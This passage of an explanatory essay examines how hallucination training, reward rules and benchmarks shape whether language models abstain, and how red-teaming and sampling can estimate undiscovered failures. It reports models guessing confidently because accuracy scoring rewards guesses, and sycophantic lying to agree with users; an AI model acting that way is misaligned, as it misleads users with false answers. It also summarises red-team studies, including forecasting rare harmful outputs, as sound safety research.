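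*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines short factual questions with unanswerable ones, so that declining is sometimes the right response. The mixture also reflects a belief about how many unanswerable questions the model needs, since too few may leave it overconfident and too many may make it refuse questions it can answer.

Long answers are harder to score because one answer can contain dozens of claims. The usual approach is to split the answer into claims and check each against a document or search results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that VeriScore, a tool that does this, can take several minutes per answer. At three minutes each, checking 100,000 answers one after another would take about 208 days. The paper tested two reasoning models on six sets of long-form questions and suggests that they hallucinate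 because their reinforcement learning had concentrated on mathematics and code. Answers in those fields are easier to check, so this may be another case where ease of checking influenced what models were trained on.

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are true favours short answers. An answer with four claims, all true, scores 100%, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them true, scores 90% despite giving the reader 14 more true facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results, and the models in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tended to write shorter answers to long-form questions.

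Newer methods therefore also reward what an answer includes. For each question, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the points a good answer should contain, using a reference document where one is available. This replaces a general preference for long answers with a specific judgment about what the reader needs to know, which may be wrong in ways that are hard to see. If the list for a question about a drug covers its uses and dosage but omits a dangerous interaction, the model isn't rewarded for mentioning it.

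*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead decides what an answer should include using facts that the base model, the version before this training, had already stated and that a check had confirmed. An answer would ideally include every relevant fact, but nobody has a complete list of those, and what the model knows can't be observed directly. The method prepares checklists of the confirmed facts beforehand, along with a model that scores truthfulness, so training needs no slow searches.

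If ten facts are relevant to a question and the base model reliably states six of them, an answer with those six can score full marks on the checklist. That suits the aim of getting a model to express what it knows. But the checklist also omits facts the base model doesn't reliably state, and no worker or user has a chance to point them out.

### How a test can steer training

Test questions can influence what a model learns even when developers never train on them, because developers try different mixtures of training data and keep the one that does best on the tests. For the first *Gemma* (2024), Google chose its fine-tuning data partly by having a large model compare answers to sets of prompts, some of them about factuality.

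For example, suppose a model errs on 30% of all questions, and a developer tests two training mixtures. The first cuts the error rate on short factual questions to 20% and has no effect on long answers. The second cuts the error rate to 15% on long answers but only to 28% on short questions. If four fifths of users' questions need long answers, the overall error rate is 28% with the first mixture and 17.6% with the second. A developer who judged them by SimpleQA would pick the first.

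It is unknown whether this has happened, but companies do treat such scores as a sign of progress. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trainers who wrote the original questions were trying to make OpenAI's models answer incorrectly, and the facts they chose now help determine how Google measures factuality.

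The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as an error, so it is like a reward with k = 0. The net score on AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics that models must answer without searching, is correct answers minus incorrect ones, which corresponds to k = 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on this test and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would consider this an improvement, while one who thought a false answer did three times as much harm as a correct one did good would consider it a step back.

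### What developers disclose

The leading developers now publish long reports on how their models behave but include little about the data that produced that behavior. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also pays workers on data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The adversarial testing may include attempts to provoke false answers, but Anthropic's description is not detailed enough to tell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training summary for the next version, released in November.

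Anthropic gives much more detail about measurement. As well as AA-Omniscience, it used an automated audit of Mythos 5.1 in which two other AI models, acting as investigators, each explored about 2,100 starting instructions. They looked for "input hallucination", such as misreporting what is in a file, among other things. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models. The starting instructions determine what kinds of situation the investigators explore.

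OpenAI discloses more about where its training data comes from. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists ChatGPT and Codex interactions from users who had not opted out, data generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. OpenAI therefore had what it needed to get hallucination examples from all four sources, but the summary doesn't connect any of this data to hallucination or give the amounts.

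Even the tests can be hard to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and left out the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. For a measured error rate of 20%, it is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 items and less than 1 point with 10,000.

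Google reports in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), in almost the same words it used in the first Gemma report more than two years earlier, that adding examples of attribution, hedging and refusal improves factuality scores without making the model worse at other things. This confirms that Google deliberately trains its open models on such examples, but it doesn't show whether workers wrote them, how Google picked the questions, or how many examples there were.

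The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for information on how Google processed the training data, and that card refers them to the 3.6 card. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI developers are, gave Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Google had told the researchers that its post-training data included "vetted instruction tuning data" and human preferences, but had not explained how it obtained them.

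Workers also influence hallucination through examples collected for other purposes, which even a fuller list of hallucination datasets would miss. Outlier's contractors write hard problems with verified solutions, which a laboratory would probably file under mathematics, operations or law. If a model learns from them to solve problems it used to get confidently wrong, it will hallucinate less on that kind of problem.

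## Does hallucination training leave whole kinds of error untouched?

Hallucination training can leave whole kinds of error untouched. In the most direct test, researchers trained a model to abstain on one kind of hallucination, and it became no better at recognising another kind. In other experiments, though, practice at abstaining on mathematics problems carried over to questions about facts. A kind of error can therefore become rarer even when the training data contains no examples of it.

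A laboratory might train a model to say "I don't know" when asked for obscure birthdays, without including any examples about railways. If the model still invents as many railway connections as before, the training has left that kind of error untouched, whereas a drop would show that the training had transferred. But the model might also keep inventing connections after being trained on hundreds of railway questions. In that case, better guesses by data workers about where models fail would not have helped, because the training data already covered railways.

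Developers rarely publish the data they use for hallucination training, so someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether an error remains because the data didn't cover it or because training on it didn't fix it. Most of the useful evidence comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves.

### The case for transfer

The argument for transfer assumes that a model computes a general signal of uncertainty, which is as strong for an unknown railway connection as for an unknown birthday. Training on birthdays could then teach the model to say "I don't know" whenever the signal is strong, so the examples would not need to cover every subject.

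Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something like this signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Before writing a token, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers calculated

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

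A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and in 97.6% of cases the margin's sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer. The test included answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance), but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

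The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. The components that favoured answering acted early, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small add-on classifier that read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and it abstained needlessly 2.5 times less often. Although it was trained on only a few datasets, it also improved decisions on other benchmarks. The models evidently contained information about unanswerability that they were not using.

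### Do signs of error carry over between tasks?

Unanswerable questions are a special case. The railway question has an answer, and a model that gets it wrong may have no signal that it is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for signs of error mostly in questions that do have answers. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether its answer was wrong. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense puzzles and film reviews, and tested it on the other nine. The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

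The probes did well on the datasets they were trained on. For one Mistral model, the AUC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics. Most probes also beat chance on datasets they had not seen. But a much simpler measure, the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer, needed no training and did about as well on those unseen datasets. The probes rarely improved on it except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill.

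This weakens the case for transfer but doesn't eliminate it, because the simple measure is itself a signal that works on several tasks, and training might teach a model to act on it. For the same Mistral model, the measure scored 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics, but only 0.53 on sentences that test for gender bias, which is barely better than chance.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that a probe's failure on a new task does not prove that the model lacks a general signal, because the probe may have picked up a narrower one. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with a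 user who claims expertise. A probe trained on every kind of falsehood did well on all of them, so a general signal existed.

Training on a skewed dataset resembles training the narrow probes, though. The general signal is of little use to a developer if training finds a narrower one instead. The model may not rely on the general signal either, since strengthening it made the model's answers slightly worse. Another difference from Orgad and colleagues' work is that the five sets contained ready-made statements, mostly written by Gemini 3 Pro. A model can probably recognise someone else's false statement more easily than its own mistake.

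*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found mixed results. A probe trained on one arithmetic task detected factual errors with an average AUC of 0.96, but a probe trained on another transferred well only when the model was prompted to judge whether a statement was true. Neither result extended to harder tasks.

The errors a model makes most consistently may be the hardest to detect from its internal states. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. Their probes could recognise questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at recognising those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Training therefore has less signal to use when a model repeats one false answer than when it is uncertain and its answers vary.

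### Training on one kind of question and testing on another

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided hallucinations along similar lines and trained models to abstain on each kind. An unassociated hallucination occurs when the model knows little about the subject and produces something plausible, such as a birthplace for an obscure person. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. To tell them apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the hallucination associated.

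They first trained LLaMA-3-8B to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The model had become more reluctant to answer in general, but it was no more likely to abstain on an associated hallucination than on a correct answer. It had not learned to recognise associated hallucinations, which were absent from its training set.

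Training the model on the missing kind of example hardly helped. When the researchers used 1,000 associated hallucinations instead, the model abstained on only 33% of new ones. Someone who saw only that result might well have concluded that the training data left out associated hallucinations, when they were the only kind it contained.

Because the data workers believe that models fail on obscure facts, they would collect mostly unassociated hallucinations. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated, 14% were associated, and the other 52% of answers were correct. A worker who asked about obscure people would therefore get a hallucination about 95% of the time, but almost never an associated one.

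If a developer trained a model on that worker's examples and the same abstention rates applied, then on 100 questions about popular subjects, wrong answers would fall from 48 to 16, but correct answers would also fall, from 52 to 37. Associated hallucinations, which the worker's theory did not predict, would rise from 29% to 62% of the remaining errors.

The study used short factual completions and fairly small models, which learned to abstain by imitating sample replies. *KARL* (2026) says this kind of training tends to make models memorise particular refusals, decline harmless questions and do poorly in new subjects. Reinforcement learning may transfer better.

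Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) report the strongest example in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used o3-mini to make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, such as by deleting a necessary number or adding an impossible condition. They then used reinforcement learning to train four models on mathematics, both with the original problems and with 10% of them replaced by unanswerable versions. A model earned a reward for solving an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one.

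The table shows how often three of the models abstained on unanswerable questions after each kind of training. The factual questions come from a set called SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Facts, ordinary training | Facts, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
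| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The training set contained no factual questions, yet this kind of error still improved, at least in the two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B even abstained more often on the factual questions than on the mathematical ones.

The result is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' result, because both the questions and the training methods differ. A model can often detect from the wording that nobody knows where all aliens are. To abstain on Obama's birthplace, it would have to withhold an answer that its training data seems to support. The aliens question also has a doubtful premise, so the experiment offers some evidence that the training transfers to questions with false premises. It doesn't show whether the training transfers to a railway question with an ordinary answer that the model gets wrong.

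Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer to questions that do have answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and had it state its confidence, p, along with each answer. One version of the reward was

2p × correct − p²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average by reporting 30%, but loses 0.27 by reporting 90%. Honest confidence therefore pays best. A separate rule can then withhold any answer whose confidence falls below the user's chosen threshold.

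The model had no training on factual questions, but its stated confidence on SimpleQA matched its accuracy about as closely as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Calibration did transfer, but this may be less useful than it sounds, because the model answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that gets 5% of questions right and reports 5% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Abstaining well requires both calibration and the ability to make that distinction.

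The researchers also had the model mark doubtful steps in a mathematical solution. It did this better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though they had rewarded it based only on the final result. This is modest evidence that training on the outcome of a whole answer can help a model judge its parts, an ability developers would want for long answers.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that abstention learned through reinforcement learning carried over to subjects outside its training. The largest gains were in mathematics, which overlapped most with the reward. On some questions, every model, including larger ones, still almost never abstained.

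None of these experiments trained a model in one language and tested it in another, or trained it on single questions and tested it in conversations. Cheang and colleagues name long answers as an open question. There is reason to expect problems across languages. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

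### The cost in needless abstention

A model can avoid every hallucination by answering nothing, so a fall in errors means little unless researchers also count the correct answers the model no longer gives. Cheang and colleagues' model abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had previously got right. The loss was smaller in Shi and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on school problems and stayed at 70% on a harder set, but it fell from 55% to 47% on 40 competition problems.

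However, all the answerable test questions in that experiment were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every non-mathematical question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. The gain on factual questions is therefore certain, but how often the model would wrongly refuse answerable ones is unknown.

Small changes in the reward can matter more than the choice of examples. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 3% of questions before training and about 99% after training with either of two standard rewards for honest confidence. With adjusted versions of the same rewards, it abstained on less than 1%. A likely explanation is that a reward based only on honest confidence fully rewards a model that declines a question and reports no confidence. Wu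 and colleagues' formula avoids this because it also rewards correct answers.

Telling a model how cautious to be doesn't always work either. In another version of their experiment, Wu and colleagues stated the penalty for a wrong answer in each prompt. The model barely adjusted to it and abstained too often even when the penalty was zero.

### Hallucinations that grading rewards

Some causes of hallucination would remain no matter which subjects were listed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training leads models to produce false statements even when the training text is perfectly accurate, and that later stages preserve these errors by rewarding guesses. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They published a revised version in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

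The first half of the argument is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Any such model can also act as a judge, by treating a statement as valid if it gives the statement a high enough probability. Suppose somebody tests this judge on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

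The full version subtracts two terms that are usually small, though one is small only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can judge it well and rarely misspells words. Birthdays don't, so a model that never saw a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364 and will sometimes produce a wrong one.

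The researchers also estimate that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably be of people who haven't appeared at all. The model has to guess those people's birthdays unless it abstains.

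A model could abstain instead of guessing, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that models often guess anyway because accuracy scoring gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way, and developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models.

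OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than the newer model, but it scores 47 points lower if each wrong answer cancels a correct one. Had o4-mini abstained at random on a further 51% of questions, its accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points. The newer model's accuracy is only two points lower, so its abstentions were mostly well chosen, assuming that the two models would be about equally accurate if they answered every question.

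Experiments also support the claim that rewards matter. In the study by Shi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut a model's abstention rate by more than 80%, because the reward never favoured "I don't know". *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a similar result from AbstentionBench, a collection of about 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or outdated information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining. In both cases, the training made an error more common on questions it had not covered, so transfer can be harmful as well as helpful.

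If incentives cause an error, adding examples on more subjects fixes it only indirectly. A developer could collect thousands of railway questions and still reward the model for guessing about bus routes. Changing the scoring rule would apply to both subjects, and to others that no data worker had considered. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

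Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, telling the models how much credit they would earn for abstaining. The models abstained more as that credit rose. But when abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Fewer than three quarters of each model's answers were therefore correct, although the models had reason to answer only when they were more than 75% sure.

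So a fair scoring rule doesn't help much when the model is overconfident. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors and, under the stated scoring rules, raised every model's score. But it would not catch a wrong answer that the model gives both times. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency checks struggle with associated hallucinations for this reason.

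### Correct answers that the model does not give

A model may also fail on a question even though its internal activity contains the correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this in open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using questions from PopQA, a set of facts about people, places and works. A later version of the March 2026 paper corrects an error that had distorted several of its figures.

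For each failure, the researchers tried to read the first token of the correct answer from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. With eight other answers, this would happen by chance about one time in nine. Across the eight main models and three methods of reading, 23% to 42% of failures were readable. A control method trained on random labels found 10% to 15%. The three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%, so it is easier to establish that some failures are readable than to establish it for any single question.

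The model writes the correct token if that token has more support than any other in the last step. When the researchers raised the correct token's support to the level typical of the model's successes, it ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. The method also requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it can't be used to repair a model. It worked at least as well on failures that were not readable, which suggests that a readable answer is not necessarily one the model had almost given.

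The most relevant result for data workers comes from pairs of prompts containing the same question with different formatting or instructions. The researchers found 18 to 45 cases per model in which only one version produced the correct answer. When they copied the internal state from the successful version into the failing one partway through the calculation, the model favored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question almost never had this effect.

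A theory based on topics can't explain these failures, because both prompts are about the same fact. A theory about the form of a prompt might explain them, and some of the students and researchers who described their beliefs did mention wording. A worker who tried only the failing version would probably record that the model hadn't learned the fact. If the laboratory then trained the model to abstain on that fact, the model would learn to withhold an answer it can give when the question is formatted differently.

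Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. When they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers per question, accuracy improved on all three tasks they tested. In some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. Training that brings out answers a model already has might therefore reduce errors without teaching it new facts, and without anyone knowing beforehand which facts were affected.

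### Which kinds of error have fallen?

Companies' own tests from 2025 and 2026 show several kinds of hallucination becoming less common.

| Kind of error | Models compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong short facts (SimpleQA) | o4-mini, then gpt-5-thinking-mini | Wrong answers fell from 75% to 26% |
| Wrong short facts (SimpleQA Verified) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro | Correct answers rose from 54.5% to 72.1% |
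| Errors like those ChatGPT users had reported | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Substantially fewer |
| Misreporting a file or other input | Earlier Claude models, then Mythos 5.1 | Significantly fewer |
| Wrong facts on many topics (AA-Omniscience) | Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1 | More wrong answers, but also more correct ones |

The first two rows may show different kinds of improvement. OpenAI's newer model made fewer errors because it abstained more, while Google's gave more correct answers. A model that learns more facts guesses less often, but it may be just as likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

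That willingness persisted in at least one leading model of early 2026. The website Live in the Future lists a "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates make sense only as shares of the questions a model did not get right. The same table lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, so on that reading it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%. The website's interpretation of the 86% as about 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one can't be right at that accuracy. This mistake is a reason for some caution about a secondary source, and all three models have since had successors, but the figures fit the argument that accuracy can rise without much improvement in abstention.

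Models also still invented meanings for unfamiliar abbreviations when Kalai and colleagues tested them. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The companies' training data may have contained few questions about abbreviations, or it may just as easily have contained plenty and the models guessed anyway.

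An error can also disappear for reasons unrelated to hallucination training. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues, assuming that both models had similar training data, attribute the difference to R1 being better suited to the task. If they are right, V3's mistake came from the way it processed words, and it could have made the mistake even if its training data had contained many spelling questions.

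## How can failures that nobody thought to look for be found or counted?

Developers can estimate how many kinds of failure a search missed, but only among the kinds that the same search could have found. To find others, they have to change which inputs people try. Randomly sampling real use is the most direct way to do this, but when failures are rare, people have to check many samples to find one. Assigned topics, more varied writers, writing assistants and AI-generated prompts can also widen a search, but each reflects someone's beliefs about where to look.

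### Counting the types that are still missing

Suppose workers have collected 1,000 failures and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new type is then about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, the reasoning behind the earlier example about birthdays. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

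chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ failures collected

This works because, if the 1,000 failures were shuffled, the last one would be a new type only if no other failure shared its type. That is true of 40 of the 1,000.

A related formula from ecology estimates how many types of failure are missing. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 40 types appear once and 20 appear twice, the estimate is 40² ÷ (2 × 20), or 40 missing types. Together, the missing types would make up about 4% of future failures, so each would account for about one failure in 1,000 on average.

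In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied both formulas to fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. One fuzzer ran on an image-processing library, and each route through the library's code counted as a type. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new route was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes by then, and since a crash would have counted as a new type, the chance that the next input would cause one was estimated to be no higher than that. Across six programs, the estimates improved as testing went on, even though the fuzzer adapts its inputs to earlier results, much as a worker does.

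With small collections the estimate can be rough. Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

where N is the number of examples. For 1,000 failures this comes to 16 percentage points, so the guarantee only places the true figure somewhere between 0% and 20%. For 100,000 failures it is 1.6 points. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of types. But it also assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same source, and a worker who writes 50 versions of one successful prompt breaks that assumption.

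The estimate also depends on who defines the types. One person could count "wrong railway route" as a single type, while another could count each pair of stations separately. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), researchers grouped written items by shared words. When they kept the groups narrow, nearly every item was its own type, and the estimated chance of finding something new stayed close to 100%. If all failures were counted under one broad type, "false statement", the estimated chance would be zero after the second failure.

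Even with sensible types, the 4% covers only failures that the same people would find by searching the same way. If all 1,000 came from single messages in English, the figure doesn't apply to long conversations or to Korean. *NOVA* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that search for new knowledge, where the estimate applies only to the current source of samples. A new brief or a retrained target model changes the source, so the count has to start again.

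Workers can also lower the estimate without learning anything about the model's other faults. If they add another 1,000 failures, all about railway connections, the estimate drops from 4% to 2%. The lower figure may accurately forecast what these workers will submit next, but a client could easily mistake it for a sign that the model has few faults left.

### Changing which inputs people try

The remedies differ in what they put in place of the workers' own choices of input, which the earlier notation called w.

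| Remedy | What decides the inputs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | Users' questions | Rare failures, and uses that don't exist yet |
| Assigned combinations | Chance, within lists that people wrote | Anything outside the lists |
| More varied writers | A wider range of beliefs | Ideas that none of the writers has |
| Writing assistant | The worker, plus the examples the assistant learned from | Ideas absent from both |
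| AI-generated prompts | Starting prompts, a reward and an AI judge | Failures that earn no reward |

In a random sample of real questions, w equals p, the distribution of what users ask. Failures then appear in the same proportions as users meet them, and if specialists check every sampled answer, they also catch errors that users never noticed. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful with a random sample too. If reviewers check 10,000 answers and find 500 errors, 40 of them of types seen only once, then about 8% of the errors that users meet are of types the reviewers have not seen.

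Rare failures are hard to find because somebody has to check so many answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the arithmetic for harmful outputs, which also applies to false ones. If 520 independent answers contain no failures of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174 (with 95% confidence). If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 59% chance that 520 answers will contain no failures. A reviewer would have to check about 3,000 answers to bring that chance below 5%, or about 30,000 if the rate is one in 10,000. At ten minutes per answer, checking 30,000 would take 5,000 hours.

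A large set of invented test questions is no substitute for real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets had a textual similarity of about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real queries. Finding no failures on one distribution of questions doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be on another, unless there is reason to think the two are linked. Kaur adds that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble what attackers write. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks that could settle this.

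Red-teamers often don't start from how people actually use a model. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, few of whom drew on user research to decide which harms to look for. Companies often brought them in just before release, which left little time to connect their work with user research.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A sample without failures still contains some information, because a model that answers a question correctly today might get it wrong one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast what will happen over many more questions. Their method has four steps:

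1. For each test question, estimate p, the chance that the model's answer shows the fault. This can mean sampling many answers, or reading the probability that the model gives to particular words.
2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to rarer questions.

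For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the fault, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, one question in 10,000 will have at least a 4.6% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance. A developer who tested 1,000 questions and saw no failures could still expect failures among 100,000.

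The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

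They also found that the total risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to produce a fault. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The forecast assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, though they point out that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings. The forecast also assumes that the straight line holds for the rarest cases. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual test question can shift the forecast.

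The first step is a more basic problem for failures that nobody has thought of, because a developer has to name a failure before estimating how likely it is. For example, the method could forecast how often a model will invent railway connections if somebody already suspects that it does and has a way to check the routes.

### Assigned combinations and more varied writers

Some failures, such as those that only a determined attacker would cause, rarely appear in real use, so developers also need people to search for them. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind model for *STAR*. For each conversation, a program picked a safety rule to break, a use case such as searching for information, and a level of hostility. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a group defined by race, gender or both. The red-teamer then chose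 a topic.

This spread the attacks evenly over the listed groups, apart from a few for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. It also revealed a pattern that workers might have missed if they had chosen which groups to target. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but combinations of the two did, so testing them separately would have given workers no reason to suspect the pattern. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men.

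The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Ten use cases, 20 topics and 12 groups make 2,400 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would provide only three or four for each. People could also keep only about five assigned or chosen features in mind, and *STAR* warns that specialists may find it hard to use their expertise under such detailed instructions.

The method also can't find failures that involve something its designers left out. The red-teamers could not upload documents, as users of some systems can. This may be one reason their conversations included nothing about image analysis or software, a common subject among the conversations that users had flagged. A similar scheme for hallucinations might combine a subject, a language and a form of question. It could then produce a railway question in Korean even if nobody suspected a problem there, but only if railways were on the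 list of subjects.

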